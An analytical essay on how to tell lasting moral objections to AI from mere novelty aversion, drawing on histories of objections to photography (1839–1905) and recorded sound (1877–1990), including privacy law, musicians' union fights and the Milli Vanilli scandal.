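# Telling durable moral objections from novelty aversion in forecasts of how people will accept AI

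## What it means for an objection to fade or to last

Some moral objections to new technologies disappear within a few years, some last for generations, and others end in a law or contract that lets the technology go ahead on conditions. Forecasting how people will take to artificial intelligence (AI) requires guessing, while the technology is still new, how a given objection will end. This is hard because the objections sound alike at the start. Two people can object to a new technology in the same words, and ten years later only one of them still objects.

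Hindsight makes it seem easier than it is to tell which objections will last. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, a psychology paper on recurring alarm about things like novels, radios and smartphones, notes that the old alarms now mostly amuse people. A 2009 post on the economics site Econlib lists many things that once disgusted people and now mostly don't, including vaccination, dissection, caesarean sections and interracial marriage. But in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an argument against human cloning, the physician Leon Kass (1998) pointed to incest, eating human flesh and mutilating a corpse, where the revulsion has not faded, though none of these is a technology. Both lists are accurate, but they don't help much with a new case because the people who wrote them already knew how things had turned out.

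### Two objectors, one sentence

Novelty aversion is dislike of a technology because it is unfamiliar, and it weakens as people get used to the technology. In *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, Smiley and Fisher (2022) isolated it by describing an unfamiliar technology to people and varying its reported age. Participants rated the technology more favourably when they believed it dated from before they were born. In three further studies, which used real technologies, a person's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it, and people who could remember life without it viewed its effect on society more negatively. So a population can lose its aversion without anybody changing their mind, as people who remember life before the technology die and younger generations grow up without the aversion.

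A moral objection is durable if the judgment that a practice is wrong stays widespread or organised after the practice has become familiar and works well. While a practice is still strange, nobody can tell a settled judgment from an aversion to novelty, and while it still works badly, moral opposition gets mixed up with complaints about defects. The label "durable" therefore applies only in hindsight. In the early years, a forecaster can at best look for signs that an objection will prove durable.

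Suppose a primary school buys a machine that reads stories aloud in a warm, convincing voice. Two mothers, Marta and Helen, each write to the head teacher that it isn't right, and that a child should hear a story from a person. Within three years, Marta's son is listening to the machine on car journeys and she has stopped noticing it. Helen's son listens to it at school, where it works perfectly, but she still thinks adults owe it to children to read to them, and she says so at every parents' meeting for a decade.

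Questioning Marta and Helen at the start would probably not have distinguished their objections. Marta was sincere, and like Helen she would have talked about warmth, attention and what children deserve. She would never have said that she wasn't used to the machine. She may not have known herself which kind of objector she was.

Psychologists have tried to study this difference by asking people what their attitudes rest on. Luttrell and Togans (2020) give the example of two people who oppose eating meat, one because they think meat production is immoral and the other because they dislike the taste. They asked people how far an attitude reflected their "core moral beliefs and convictions", then measured the attitude again later. In the study on alcohol, 607 students answered the first survey and 454 of them answered again about two months later. Among students who saw their view as more of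 a moral matter, a one-point difference in the first answer went with a 0.83-point difference in the second, compared with 0.67 points among those who saw it as less of one. The same pattern held on average across five studies and 19 topics, though its strength varied by topic. A moral basis does seem to make an attitude somewhat more stable, but the longest gap between surveys was two months, and Marta took three years.

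Moral vocabulary is a worse guide to whether an objection will last than what people report about their reasons. *How Emotions and Moral Values Shape the Stability of our Attitude* (Phillips, 2025) analyses more than 15 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines by 1.7 million people, tracking how often each person's stance stayed the same from one tweet to the next. People who used moral language switched sides more often overall. The exceptions were appeals to care, usually classed as an individualising argument (from harm, fairness or liberty), and appeals to group loyalty, usually classed as a binding one (from purity, authority or group loyalty). People who tweet repeatedly about vaccines during a pandemic are an unusual sample, and changes between tweets aren't changes over a decade, but the result is still a reason not to judge how durable an objection is by its wording.

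### What the objector objects to

Helen's sentence also leaves the scope of her objection unclear. She might object to every use of the story machine, or only to its use with small children, in which case she might be happy for a blind neighbour to own one.

Kass objected to cloning itself. He rejected the view that it is a neutral technique whose good or bad depends on the motives of the people using it. He thought no loving parent could redeem cloning, because the wrong lay in making a child that way. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a paper on public support for military AI in nine countries, measures opposition to one particular use. It asks people whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Someone could agree with all three and still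 want the army to schedule its lorry repairs with AI. The survey items are well suited to testing whether opposition to the weapons spreads to other military uses.

How long a forecaster can expect an objection to last depends partly on whether it is to a technology as such or to one use of it. Every harmless application makes an objection to the technology harder to maintain, because the objector has to explain what is wrong with that application too. An objection to one use can last while the technology spreads everywhere else. For example, nearly everyone minds a hidden camera in a changing room, even though hardly anyone now minds cameras in general.

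Forecasters also need to separate practical complaints (it works badly) from moral ones (it is wrong even if it works). People often put practical complaints in moral language. "It's irresponsible to let a machine diagnose patients" may be a remark about error rates, in which case lower error rates will answer it. Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate the two in a survey of 2,357 American adults, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first for AI as it then was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and for less money. The public supported automating 30% of occupations in the first round and 58% in the second. The imagined improvement made no difference for clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

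According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), principle-based objections of this second sort "persist regardless of capability". That is true in a narrow sense, since participants kept their view when they imagined an improved machine in a single sitting, a much weaker test than living with the machine for twenty years. Objectors can also be consequence-insensitive, meaning they report that no benefit or proof of safety would change their judgment. Most American opponents of AI did so in research excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), but they may still get used to it.

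Practical complaints fade as a technology improves, and novelty aversion fades as people get used to it. With most successful technologies, both changes happen in the same years, so a decline in opposition doesn't show which of them caused it.

### Four measures of fading

To tell whether an objection has faded, a forecaster can check what people tell pollsters, whether they are willing to use the technology, what the law permits, and whether anyone still organises against it.

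Stated approval is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys about AI and finds more negative than positive views in each. The results still varied considerably with the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, and only 9% said they were more excited. Answers also change over short periods. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans were favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. It seems unlikely that many people revised a moral judgment in the month it took net approval to rise ten points. To tell whether an objection lasts, a forecaster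 needs answers to the same question over many years.

Smiley and Fisher's results suggest that aversion to a technology should be weakest among people who were youngest when it arrived. But McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Simple unfamiliarity therefore doesn't look like a good explanation for their concern.

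People often use technology they disapprove of. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same poll, 69% said that AI would weaken the bonds between people, and 39% of users said that using chatbots sometimes felt like cheating. People use things they disapprove of because an employer expects it, because everyone else does, or because the harm they worry about falls on society at large and their own abstaining wouldn't prevent it. People also don't use many things they have no objection to, as when people without gardens don't buy lawnmowers. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), a study of moral judgments about AI applications, seems about right to call moral acceptance "a crucial but not sufficient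 predictor of technology adoption".

Law changes more slowly than either. A ban can outlast the feeling that produced it because repealing it wins politicians few votes, and a legislature may leave unregulated something most voters dislike. The absence of a law is especially hard to interpret, since it may mean that nobody objects or that nobody has yet brought a case.

Organised opposition means churches, trade unions, professional bodies and campaign groups that spend money and time opposing a practice. Polls measure almost none of it. If 8% of the public opposes a practice, it matters a lot whether they are scattered and mildly annoyed or have an office, a mailing list and a lawyer.

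Approval and use show what most people think and do, while law and organisation mostly reflect the few who care enough to act, so it is normal for these measures to disagree. An objection has clearly faded when people approve of the technology, use it without comment, regulate it like anything else and run no campaigns against it. If people use it heavily and complain about it in polls, but nobody organises against it, the objection is closer to fading than to lasting. An objection counts as durable if a small minority has a standing organisation and some restrictive law to defend, even if most people have forgotten the dispute, because such groups can decide what a hospital or a broadcaster is able to do.

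### Settled by a rule

Besides fading or lasting, an objection can be settled by a rule. People write the objection into law, contract or custom, usually as a requirement of consent, payment or disclosure, and then accept the technology. Suppose the school agrees that the story machine will read only to children whose parents consent, that teachers will tell the children it is a machine, and that the actress whose voice it copies will get a fee. Most of the parents who complained now stop, but they will complain again if the school quietly drops the consent forms. We can tell a settled objection from a faded one by whether people object again when somebody breaks the rule.

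Kass thought that accepting settlements like this meant losing the argument. Piecemeal policymaking, he wrote, "tends to grind down large questions of morals into small questions of procedure". He complained that the liberal view of cloning recognizes only two moral limits, informed consent and the avoidance of bodily harm, and that people who hold it dismiss any other worry as merely symbolic. He has a point that a rule can satisfy only some objectors. A fee settles the actress's objection because she wanted to be paid, but no consent form would address Helen's, which is that an adult should do the reading.

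The three outcomes therefore apply to objections, and objections to a single technology can have all three. Marta's unease at the story machine fades, the actress's grievance ends in a contract, and Helen continues to object.

### Lasting is not the same as being right

A forecast that an objection will last is a claim about what people will think, not about whether the objection is correct. Philosophers make a similar distinction between the acceptance of a technology and its acceptability. A sound objection can fade. Perhaps children do lose something when machines read to them, but after thirty years no adult is left who can make the comparison. Hostility to interracial marriage lasted for a very long time even though it was unsound.

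Kass and the Econlib post agree that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. Kass added that this was "not always for the better", and the post answers that it was often very much for the better. Its author still feels faint at the sight of a syringe but has the injection anyway if, on reflection, it seems worthwhile. Kass's reply, in effect, is that in crucial cases the feeling contains a judgment people can't fully put into words, and that those who would dismiss it bear the burden of argument. He also insisted that the strangeness of cloning was not what repelled people. Marta would have said the same about the story machine, and she would have been wrong about herself, so his assurance is weak evidence. But if Kass was wrong about the source of the feeling, that would show only that the feeling was poor evidence against cloning.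 His other arguments, such as those about the child's identity and consent, would still need to be judged separately.

How an objection faded helps show whether it was sound. If people feared a specific harm, looked for it over many years and didn't find it, their change of mind is evidence that the fear was mistaken. If they just stopped noticing, their change of mind is weak evidence either way, because people get used to good and bad practices alike. Kass quoted Dostoevsky's line that man gets used to everything.

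People in disputes often ignore this distinction. Promoters of a technology argue that the public will come round, as though that answered the objection, and opponents treat the same prediction as proof that the technology corrupts people's moral sense. *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, a philosophical survey, identifies eight answers to how the prospect of moral change should affect moral views today and endorses none of them. A forecaster doesn't have to choose among them, only to avoid treating a prediction that an objection will fade as a reason why it should fade.

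### The cases

The evidence on how objections end comes from five histories. The first two cover photography from 1839 to 1905 and recorded sound from 1877 to 1990, including musicians' fears for their livelihoods. The third covers organ transplants from 1954, which raised questions about the bodies of the dead and the living. The fourth covers the moral dispute over in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilising of an egg outside the body, which began in 1969, before any child was born by it. The fifth covers projected performers, dead or invented singers who appear on stage as images. They date only from 2009, so how objections to them will end is the least certain.

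The forecasts concern AI personas and AI agents. An AI persona is a system that its makers present as a character or person, such as a companion, a synthetic actor or a simulation of someone who has died. An AI agent is a system that acts or makes decisions on someone's behalf with little or no step-by-step approval. It might pay an invoice or, in the case *Beyond Killer Robots* covers, choose whom to kill.

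## Objections to photography, 1839 to 1905

Photography became public in 1839, when the French state acquired Louis Daguerre's process for fixing an image on a silvered plate and released it to everyone. Over the next decades some people called the camera impious, some said it was ruining art, and some objected to strangers using pictures of them without asking. Nobody ran opinion polls then, so the record of what people did is better than the evidence of what they thought, which comes from critics, newspapers and court papers and overrepresents people with strong views.

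### Impiety

The most quoted religious attack on photography supposedly comes from a Leipzig newspaper. The writer called even the wish to fix a mirror image blasphemous, because God made man in his own image and no human machine could capture God's image. The German critic Walter Benjamin quoted the passage in a 1931 essay, translated in his *Selected Writings* (1999), and complained that the nineteenth-century debate about photography never got beyond this argument.

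*Archéologie de la « Petite histoire de la photographie »* (Gunthert, 2010) points out that Benjamin copied the passage from a memoir by the poet Max Dauthendey, first published in 1912, and not from the newspaper. The memoir is about Dauthendey's father, Carl Albert, who made daguerreotypes (photographs on silvered plates) in Leipzig in the early 1840s.

Nobody has found the original article. According to a note in the essay *Daguerre, Christian Prometheus*, historians can't trace a newspaper under either of the titles given for it, and in 1949 Erich Stenger argued that Dauthendey had invented the text, a view several others later shared. The note leaves the question open, because a *Leipziger Tageblatt und Anzeiger* did exist from 1833 to 1905 and anyone can now read it online. German scholars seem to have concluded that Dauthendey wrote or reworked the text. Kemp's anthology *Theorie der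 Fotografie 1839-1912* prints his name beside the newspaper's, and Leuschner's *Der Photopionier Carl Albert Dauthendey* calls the passage a notorious "forgery" or "free reworking". Some accounts date the article to 1839 and others to 1841.

The wording is also suspicious. In a longer version, the writer warns that people will become godless and vain if everyone can have their mirror image by the dozen, for pennies. But a daguerreotype was a single plate that nobody could print from, and according to Benjamin it cost an average of 25 gold francs in 1839. Cheap portraits by the dozen arrived with the visiting-card photograph, which the Paris photographer Disdéri patented in 1854. A preacher in 1839 could have predicted this, but the sentence reads more like it was written later.

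The memoir is also unreliable in general. Zimmermann finds in *Das Brautphoto Carl Albert Dauthendeys* (2021) that readers sometimes can't tell whether the father or the son is speaking. Leuschner suspects in *Eine Etappe der Historisierung* that the son, when describing the 1870s, attributed slogans from around 1900 to his father.

Nearly every history of photography repeats a similar legend, in which the painter Paul Delaroche exclaims "From today, painting is dead!" at his first sight of a daguerreotype. Newhall, in *Eighteen Thirty-Nine*, contrasts this with a letter in which Delaroche called the invention an immense service to art. Some securely dated early reactions were delighted. Edgar Allan Poe, in an article of January 1840 reproduced on the photography site Luminous-Lint, called the daguerreotype perhaps the most extraordinary triumph of modern science.

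The Leipzig passage is often cited as an example of a moral panic that faded, so its authorship matters for forecasting. If Dauthendey wrote it, it shows only what a poet in 1912 imagined a pious man of 1839 would have said. Some people probably were horrified in 1839, but we don't know how many. Estimates of how often early objections fade will be too high if they are based on counting such anecdotes, because some of the objections may never have existed.

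The better-documented religious objections rest on rules much older than the camera. Many Amish people refuse to pose for photographs, citing the commandment against graven images and the danger of pride. Members of Hutterite farming colonies in Alberta refused for similar reasons to be photographed for driving licences. The province exempted them for almost thirty years but ended the exemption in 2003, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that decision by four votes to three in 2009.

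Muslim jurists have disagreed about whether the Prophet's condemnations of image-makers extend to photographs. Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, a grand mufti of Egypt in the early twentieth century, thought they did not, since a camera only preserves a reflection that God has already made. The Saudi scholar Abd al-Aziz ibn Baz applied them to photographs of living beings, with exceptions for necessities such as identity papers.

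The religious objection to photography has clearly faded among most believers, if they ever held it. They take photographs constantly, and governments require them. In 1963 the Second Vatican Council claimed an "inherent right" for the Catholic Church to use the mass media. The objection is durable among the Amish and the Hutterites because their communities teach it to each generation and will go to court for it. Familiarity doesn't weaken it, since these objectors already know what a photograph is.

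### Art

Baudelaire attacked photography in his review of the Salon of 1859, the year Paris first exhibited photographs alongside its annual show of painting and sculpture. He argued that the public believes art is the exact reproduction of nature, and concludes that photography is art because it seems to guarantee exactness. Baudelaire rejected this view of art because he thought art came from the imagination, the "queen of the faculties", which a machine lacks. He also thought the fashion for photography was bad for people. He wrote that a "vengeful God" had granted the crowd's wish and sent Daguerre as its messiah, and that everyone had rushed like Narcissus to look at themselves on a scrap of metal.

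No improvement in cameras could have answered Baudelaire's objection, because he didn't think exactness was the point of art. But he objected to only one use of photography. He was content for travellers, naturalists and archivists to use it, as long as it remained the humble servant of the arts and sciences. He also sat for photographers, including Étienne Carjat.

Other people in the art world disagreed from the start. The critic Philippe Burty, writing in the same year, praised Daguerre by comparing him to Prometheus. According to Benjamin, most painters of miniature portraits had already turned to photography by 1840, at first as a sideline. Opponents organised briefly in 1862, when Ingres and other French painters signed a protest against treating photographs as works of art. The law went against them, and in 1884 the United States Supreme Court held that a portrait photograph of Oscar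 Wilde was the work of an author and protected by copyright.

Critics took much longer to drop their objections. Kemp includes surveys from 1893 and 1908 on whether the camera was art's friend or its enemy, and whether photography could produce works of art at all. In 1893 Alfred Lichtwark, the director of Hamburg's art museum, put on an exhibition of amateur photographs there. As Leuschner recounts, Lichtwark and other champions of art photography despised the commercial studios, with their painted backdrops and retouched faces, for giving a tasteless public what it wanted. Baudelaire had made much the same complaint about photography as a whole, and photographers were now making part of it against each other.

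According to Zimmermann, photography reached the centre of the art market, the museums and academic art history only in the 1960s and 1970s. The public had accepted photographs within a generation, but the objection that they weren't art took about a century to disappear from these institutions. Familiarity can't fully explain why it faded, because everybody was used to photographs by the 1870s. It seems to have helped that photographers accepted Baudelaire's standard, imagination, and tried to show it at work in their pictures. Benjamin thought this a mistake, since they were seeking approval from an authority that photography was overturning. No rule was needed to settle the objection.

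### The unauthorised portrait

Early photographers could hardly take anyone by surprise, because sitters had to come to them and keep still, and could set terms. George Eastman's Kodak of 1888 changed that. Customers pressed a button, mailed the camera to the factory, and got it back with their prints and a fresh roll of film. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*, Eastman's company had sold 1.2 million cameras by 1905, and nearly a third of Americans had taken up photography. People called the enthusiasts "Kodak fiends". Newspapers told their readers to "beware the Kodak" but paid twice as much for secretly taken pictures of famous people as for studio portraits.

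Much of the harm came from portraits that people had sat for willingly. Commercial modelling did not yet exist, so advertisers who wanted a respectable face bought portraits from photographers without telling the sitters. In 1904 a widow named Elizabeth Peck, who drank no alcohol, had her portrait taken in a small Iowa town. Newspapers across the country later ran it in advertisements for Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey. A worse case came in 1888, when the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer for selling pictures that joined the heads of real women to other women's naked bodies.

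In December 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. They blamed "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" for invading private life, and argued that existing law gave little protection against strangers. A customer could sue a studio photographer who sold her portrait, because he had broken an implied promise, but a stranger with a snapshot camera had made no such promise. Warren and Brandeis proposed that judges recognise a right to privacy enforceable against anyone. They argued that English courts had for years stopped people from publishing private letters and drawings in the name of property, but were really protecting an "inviolate personality".

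Abigail Roberson was a teenager in Rochester, New York, when she found that a flour company was using her portrait in its advertising. The company and its printers had circulated about 25,000 copies, headed "Flour of the Family", in shops, warehouses and saloons. People who recognised her jeered at her, and she took to her bed with nervous shock. She sued for $15,000 and an order to stop the advertisements. Two lower courts sided with her, but in June 1902 New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three.

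In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), Chief Judge Alton Parker worried mostly about where a right to privacy would stop. Roberson had no claim in libel as she had pleaded it, because the portrait was a good likeness and didn't defame her. If a court banned the picture merely because she hated the publicity, he reasoned, it would also have to ban a picture snapped in the street, then a written description of somebody's looks, then a neighbour's spoken remark. He expected lawsuits "bordering upon the absurd". But he added that the legislature could forbid using people's pictures in advertising without their consent, since a statute would reach only the cases it named.

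The newspapers were furious, and the legislature responded at its next session. New York's 1903 statute made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent from that person or, for a minor, from a parent or guardian. The injured person could also sue for damages and an order stopping the use, and a jury could add punitive damages if the user had acted knowingly.

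The statute still let anyone photograph a stranger in the street, keep the picture and show it to friends. Newspapers could print it with a news story, because the courts soon decided that news was not "trade". The statute also did not change the law on gossip, unkind descriptions or the use of dead people's faces. Legislatures took up the last of these much later, in laws on replicas of dead performers.

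The judge himself soon encountered one of these gaps. While seeking the Democratic nomination for president in 1904, he told the Associated Press that he reserved the right to stand with his hands in his pockets without fear of "some fellow with a camera". Roberson publicly replied that he had no such right. According to Smithsonian magazine, she was correct and still would be today.

Georgia's Supreme Court unanimously recognised a right to privacy without a statute in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905). An insurer had printed a photograph of the artist Paolo Pavesich in an Atlanta newspaper, looking prosperous beside a shabby man who had supposedly failed to insure himself. The advertisement attributed praise of the company to Pavesich, who had never bought a policy from it. The court derived the right from natural law and rejected the reasoning in *Roberson*, but accepted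 that the right had limits, including the freedom of the press. Courts in nearly every other state eventually followed Georgia.

A rule settled the objection to commercial use of people's photographs only thirteen to fifteen years after Warren and Brandeis wrote. People kept buying cameras while they complained, and they still sue when an advertiser breaks the rule. No such rule settled the objection to being photographed in public by strangers. Most people put up with it, though the candidate's outburst shows that some minded a good deal.

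### What was visible in 1890

An observer in 1890 could have noticed that the people who complained about unauthorised portraits did not object to photography itself. They sat for portraits, and many owned cameras, but they wanted photographers and advertisers to ask permission first. Asking permission would not have resolved Baudelaire's objection to photography, or an Amish farmer's.

People had also raised the same objection about etchings, so unfamiliarity with photography can't explain it. In 1849 Prince Albert stopped a publisher from exhibiting and cataloguing etchings that he and Queen Victoria had made for their own amusement, a case that Parker discusses at length. In 1888 an English judge stopped a photographer from selling a customer's portrait as a Christmas card. Better technology wasn't going to help, because every cheaper and quicker camera made the offence easier to commit.

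The same observer would probably have misjudged the scope of the rule. Warren and Brandeis, the most persuasive writers on the subject, mainly wanted protection from gossip columns and snapshots. Americans first got protection from the use of their faces in flour and insurance advertisements, where someone was profiting from the image and written consent would have made the use acceptable.

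## Objections to recorded sound, 1877 to 1990

Thomas Edison recorded a human voice and played it back in 1877, but for about twenty years most people treated the phonograph as a curiosity or an office dictating machine. Some of the earliest unease was about hearing the dead. Edison suggested in 1878 that families might use the phonograph to keep the last words of dying relatives. In December 1890, a year after the poet Robert Browning died, admirers met in London to hear a cylinder on which he had tried to recite one of his poems and forgotten the words. His sister was horrified that they had made an entertainment of his voice. Her reaction is weak evidence of what the public felt, and recordings of the dead proved less contentious than projecting a dead singer's image on a stage. No campaign or law followed the Browning meeting, and Enrico Caruso's records kept selling after he died in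 1921.

People fought much harder over what recordings would do to music and musicians, and over recordings that posed as live performances.

### The disappearing amateur

John Philip Sousa, the bandleader who wrote "The Stars and Stripes Forever", attacked the phonograph and the player piano (which plays itself from a perforated paper roll) in a 1906 magazine article, *The Menace of Mechanical Music*. He argued first that composers had struggled for centuries to put soul into music, and that the machines would reduce it again to wheels, cogs and cylinders. He also argued that students needed a living musician to imitate, and he couldn't imagine a phonograph inspiring the next Mozart to learn technique.

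The rest of Sousa's argument was a prediction. He thought Americans loved music because so many of them made it, in singing schools, in village bands and at home. Since a machine gives a family music without any practice, he expected children to stop practising, parents to stop buying instruments, and teachers to run out of pupils, until only the machine and the professional remained. He believed that sales of the cheaper instruments were already falling. He also predicted that Americans' throats and chests would weaken, that mothers would play phonographs instead of singing lullabies, and that regiments would march to war behind a giant phonograph on a car.

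Sousa was wrong that machines were already cutting into instrument sales, at least for pianos. Americans bought 171,138 new pianos in 1900, 261,197 in 1904 and 364,545 in 1909, according to trade figures in Bluebook of Pianos' *U.S. Piano Sales History*. But more and more of these were player pianos. Census figures reproduced by Mechanical Music Digest, an enthusiasts' forum, put player pianos at 194,855 of the 347,589 pianos sold in 1923. That leaves about 153,000 ordinary ones, fewer than the total for 1900, when player pianos were still rare. *Miscellaneous Products*, a chapter of an economic study of American manufacturing, dates the peak for ordinary uprights to 1909. So machines did displace instruments for a while, but only after Sousa had made his claim.

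Sales of player pianos then fell faster than sales of ordinary pianos, to 2,744 in 1931, as radio and then the Depression reduced sales across the whole trade. Total piano sales recovered to 282,172 in 1978, but the population had more than doubled since 1909, so sales per person were less than a third of their 1909 level. In 2007 Americans bought only 62,536 new pianos.

Teaching held up better. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 92,000 musicians and music teachers in 1900, 139,000 in 1910, 165,000 in 1930 and 166,000 in 1950. Because it counted the two occupations together, the number of teachers could have fallen even as the total rose, and after 1930 the total grew more slowly than the population.

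Amateur musicians did not disappear. Lyons's *Americans Want Music Students to Play On* (2003) reports a Gallup poll of 1,005 Americans aged 12 and over in which 37% said they played an instrument. The instrument trade paid for the poll, and without an equivalent from 1906 it can't show how far playing had declined. It suggests that schools took over some of the teaching once done at home, since 30% of the players first learned through lessons at school and 26% through private lessons. In Germany, the music information centre miz counts 16.3 million people who make music in their free time, about a fifth of the population over six.

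Sousa may have been closest to the truth about the decline of singing together, which nobody measured. He told Congress in June 1906 that when he was a boy in Washington, young people sang together in front of every house on summer evenings, and that now he heard only "these infernal machines". Senator Reed Smoot suggested that people sang less because they no longer lived as close to nature. Sousa agreed, then immediately resumed his complaint about the machines.

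Sousa told his readers that personal interest partly swayed him, and that composers earned nothing when companies recorded their work. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, concludes that money was his main reason for writing, though his concern for amateur musicians may also have been sincere. People who played Sousa's marches at home bought tickets to hear his band, and people who heard the band bought the sheet music. Records threatened sales of both. As a young man, Sousa orchestrated and conducted a production of *H.M.S. Pinafore* that paid Arthur Sullivan nothing. His band made some 1,770 recordings, although he conducted only three of the sessions, all after 1906.

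A newspaper pointed out at the time that the law Sousa wanted would only make phonograph manufacturers pay royalties, not abolish the phonograph. Royalties were an odd remedy for the harm he described, since a child who listens instead of practising does so whether or not the composer is paid. By 1923, when a music magazine arranged for him to meet Edison, Sousa was collecting his royalties, and he said the talking machine had done more to promote good musical taste than any other agency in the world. According to Warfield, he did not mention amateurs. His objection to unpaid copying led to a rule, but the fear for amateur music lost its most famous spokesman and faded without producing one, even though part of what he predicted had happened.

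### A fee on every record

In February 1908 the United States Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of the sheet music, so its makers owed the composer nothing. Congress changed the law in March 1909. Composers could now refuse permission for the first recording of a piece, but once one company had permission, any other could record it by paying two cents a copy. Congress added this compulsory licence to prevent a single firm from monopolising the rights. The composer's veto was weaker than the one New York's 1903 statute had given people over their portraits. Sousa had wanted absolute control of his compositions, and in 1924 he was still complaining that the licence had cost him money. But composers had established that record companies should pay them.

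The act gave nothing to the musicians who played on the records, though this mattered little to them at first. In *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the American Federation of Musicians, Leiter (1953) argues that early records gave people a taste for music and so created more work than they destroyed. Silent films created much more work, because cinemas needed musicians to accompany them. By 1926 theatres employed 22,000 musicians, about ten times as many as before the film industry developed.

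That year Warner Brothers showed a film with synchronised sound in New York. A fifteen-piece orchestra cost a cinema $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large house cost at most $15,000 to install. Fewer than 14,000 musicians still had theatre jobs in 1930, and the number then fell to around 5,000 and stayed there for years. Film studios created about 200 well-paid recording jobs. Hundreds of players travelled to Los Angeles hoping for one, and many had to borrow the fare home.

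The union's president, Joseph Weber, thought it was hopeless to fight the technology and set out to turn the public against it. His campaign claimed that "canned music" debased the art, and avoided presenting the dispute as workers against machines. TIME's *Weber v. Robots* describes an advertisement that appeared in some 600 newspapers, showing a robot brutally plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. Gizmodo's *Robots vs Musicians* reproduces a 1931 advertisement that warned of "corruption of taste" and "destruction of art". Readers could join a Music Defense League by mailing in a coupon, and more than three million coupons came in.

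Leiter credits the campaign, which cost nearly a million dollars, with slightly slowing the loss of jobs. A New York reporter asked six people about it, and five said they would like the cinema orchestras back. But the coupon committed nobody to anything, and cinema owners looked at their costs and ignored the coupons. Audiences generally didn't protest when the orchestras disappeared.

James Petrillo, who ran the union's Chicago branch, objected that a musician who made a record was building the machine that would replace him, which other displaced workers had not had to do. He had never cared much for the argument about debased art. The union tried the courts first. It had record companies print "for home use only" on their labels to keep radio stations from broadcasting the records, but in 1940 a federal appeals court decided that a bandleader's rights ended when the record was sold.

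Petrillo became national president in the same year, and from 1 August 1942 he forbade union members to make records. In a Gallup poll that summer, 73% of Americans wanted the government to take legal action to stop him and 12% did not. The poll was about a wartime strike, so respondents may still have cared about musicians who had lost their jobs, but the musicians clearly lacked public support.

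In February 1943 the union demanded a fee on every record, to be paid into a fund that would hire unemployed musicians. The companies replied that they had no duty to support people they had never employed. Decca agreed to the fee that September, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out. While they did, Petrillo turned down a personal request from President Roosevelt to end the ban. The two companies signed in November 1944, partly because they were afraid of losing their artists to Decca. The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one.

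Petrillo's complaint was about lost income, so the two sides could negotiate a payment. Payment could not have settled Weber's complaint that canned music corrupts taste, because any such harm would be just as great after the company paid.

The musicians who had lost the most got little of the money. By the end of 1947 the fund had collected more than $4.5 million, which the union spent on nearly 19,000 free performances in schools, veterans' hospitals and similar places. These provided some 450,000 single engagements at an average of about ten dollars each, whereas a theatre player in the 1920s had earned around $60 a week. Some members complained that local branches gave the work to favourites who already had jobs.

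Theatres employed only 4,085 musicians in 1950. Radio stations, the union's real target, paid nothing extra under the settlement, and in 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 stations employed musicians year-round. The Lea Act of 1946 had already made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed. For the rest of the century, American radio stations could play a record without paying the performers.

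The public soon forgot the cinema orchestras, but musicians remembered them and kept resisting replacement where they still had bargaining power. In March 2003, Broadway musicians struck for four days when producers wanted to cut the minimum size of theatre orchestras and had computerised accompaniment ready to replace players.

### Recordings that pose as performances

Union musicians had also complained in 1930 that radio stations were playing records while letting listeners believe that a band was in the studio. Leiter notes that regulators required stations to announce records as records, though stations evidently broke the rule. As audiences got used to recorded programmes, regulators dropped the part of the rule that had become pointless and kept the part about deception. The present federal rule covers recordings where the time of the events matters, and recordings that a station tries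 to pass off as live.

Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan, who performed as Milli Vanilli, won the Grammy award for best new artist in February 1990. In November their producer, Frank Farian, admitted that neither of them had sung on their records. The academy that gives the Grammys withdrew the award within days, which it had never done before. Buyers sued, and a settlement let them claim refunds of a few dollars.

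Unfamiliarity can't explain the reaction against Milli Vanilli. Americans had been buying records for about ninety years and had watched singers mime on television for decades. The songs also sounded exactly as they had before the duo's producer, Frank Farian, spoke out. Miming alone doesn't seem to have been the offence either. The duo's career continued for more than a year after a recording jammed at a 1989 show in Connecticut and repeated half a line over and over. Fans turned on them after learning that the voices belonged to other people.

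The singer Martha Wash had the same grievance, but as the person whose voice was used. In the video for C+C Music Factory's "Gonna Make You Sweat", also from 1990, another woman mimed to her vocals. Wash sued, and as part of the settlement the record company asked MTV to show a notice crediting her. Listeners would later ask whose voice they were hearing from synthetic singers, too.

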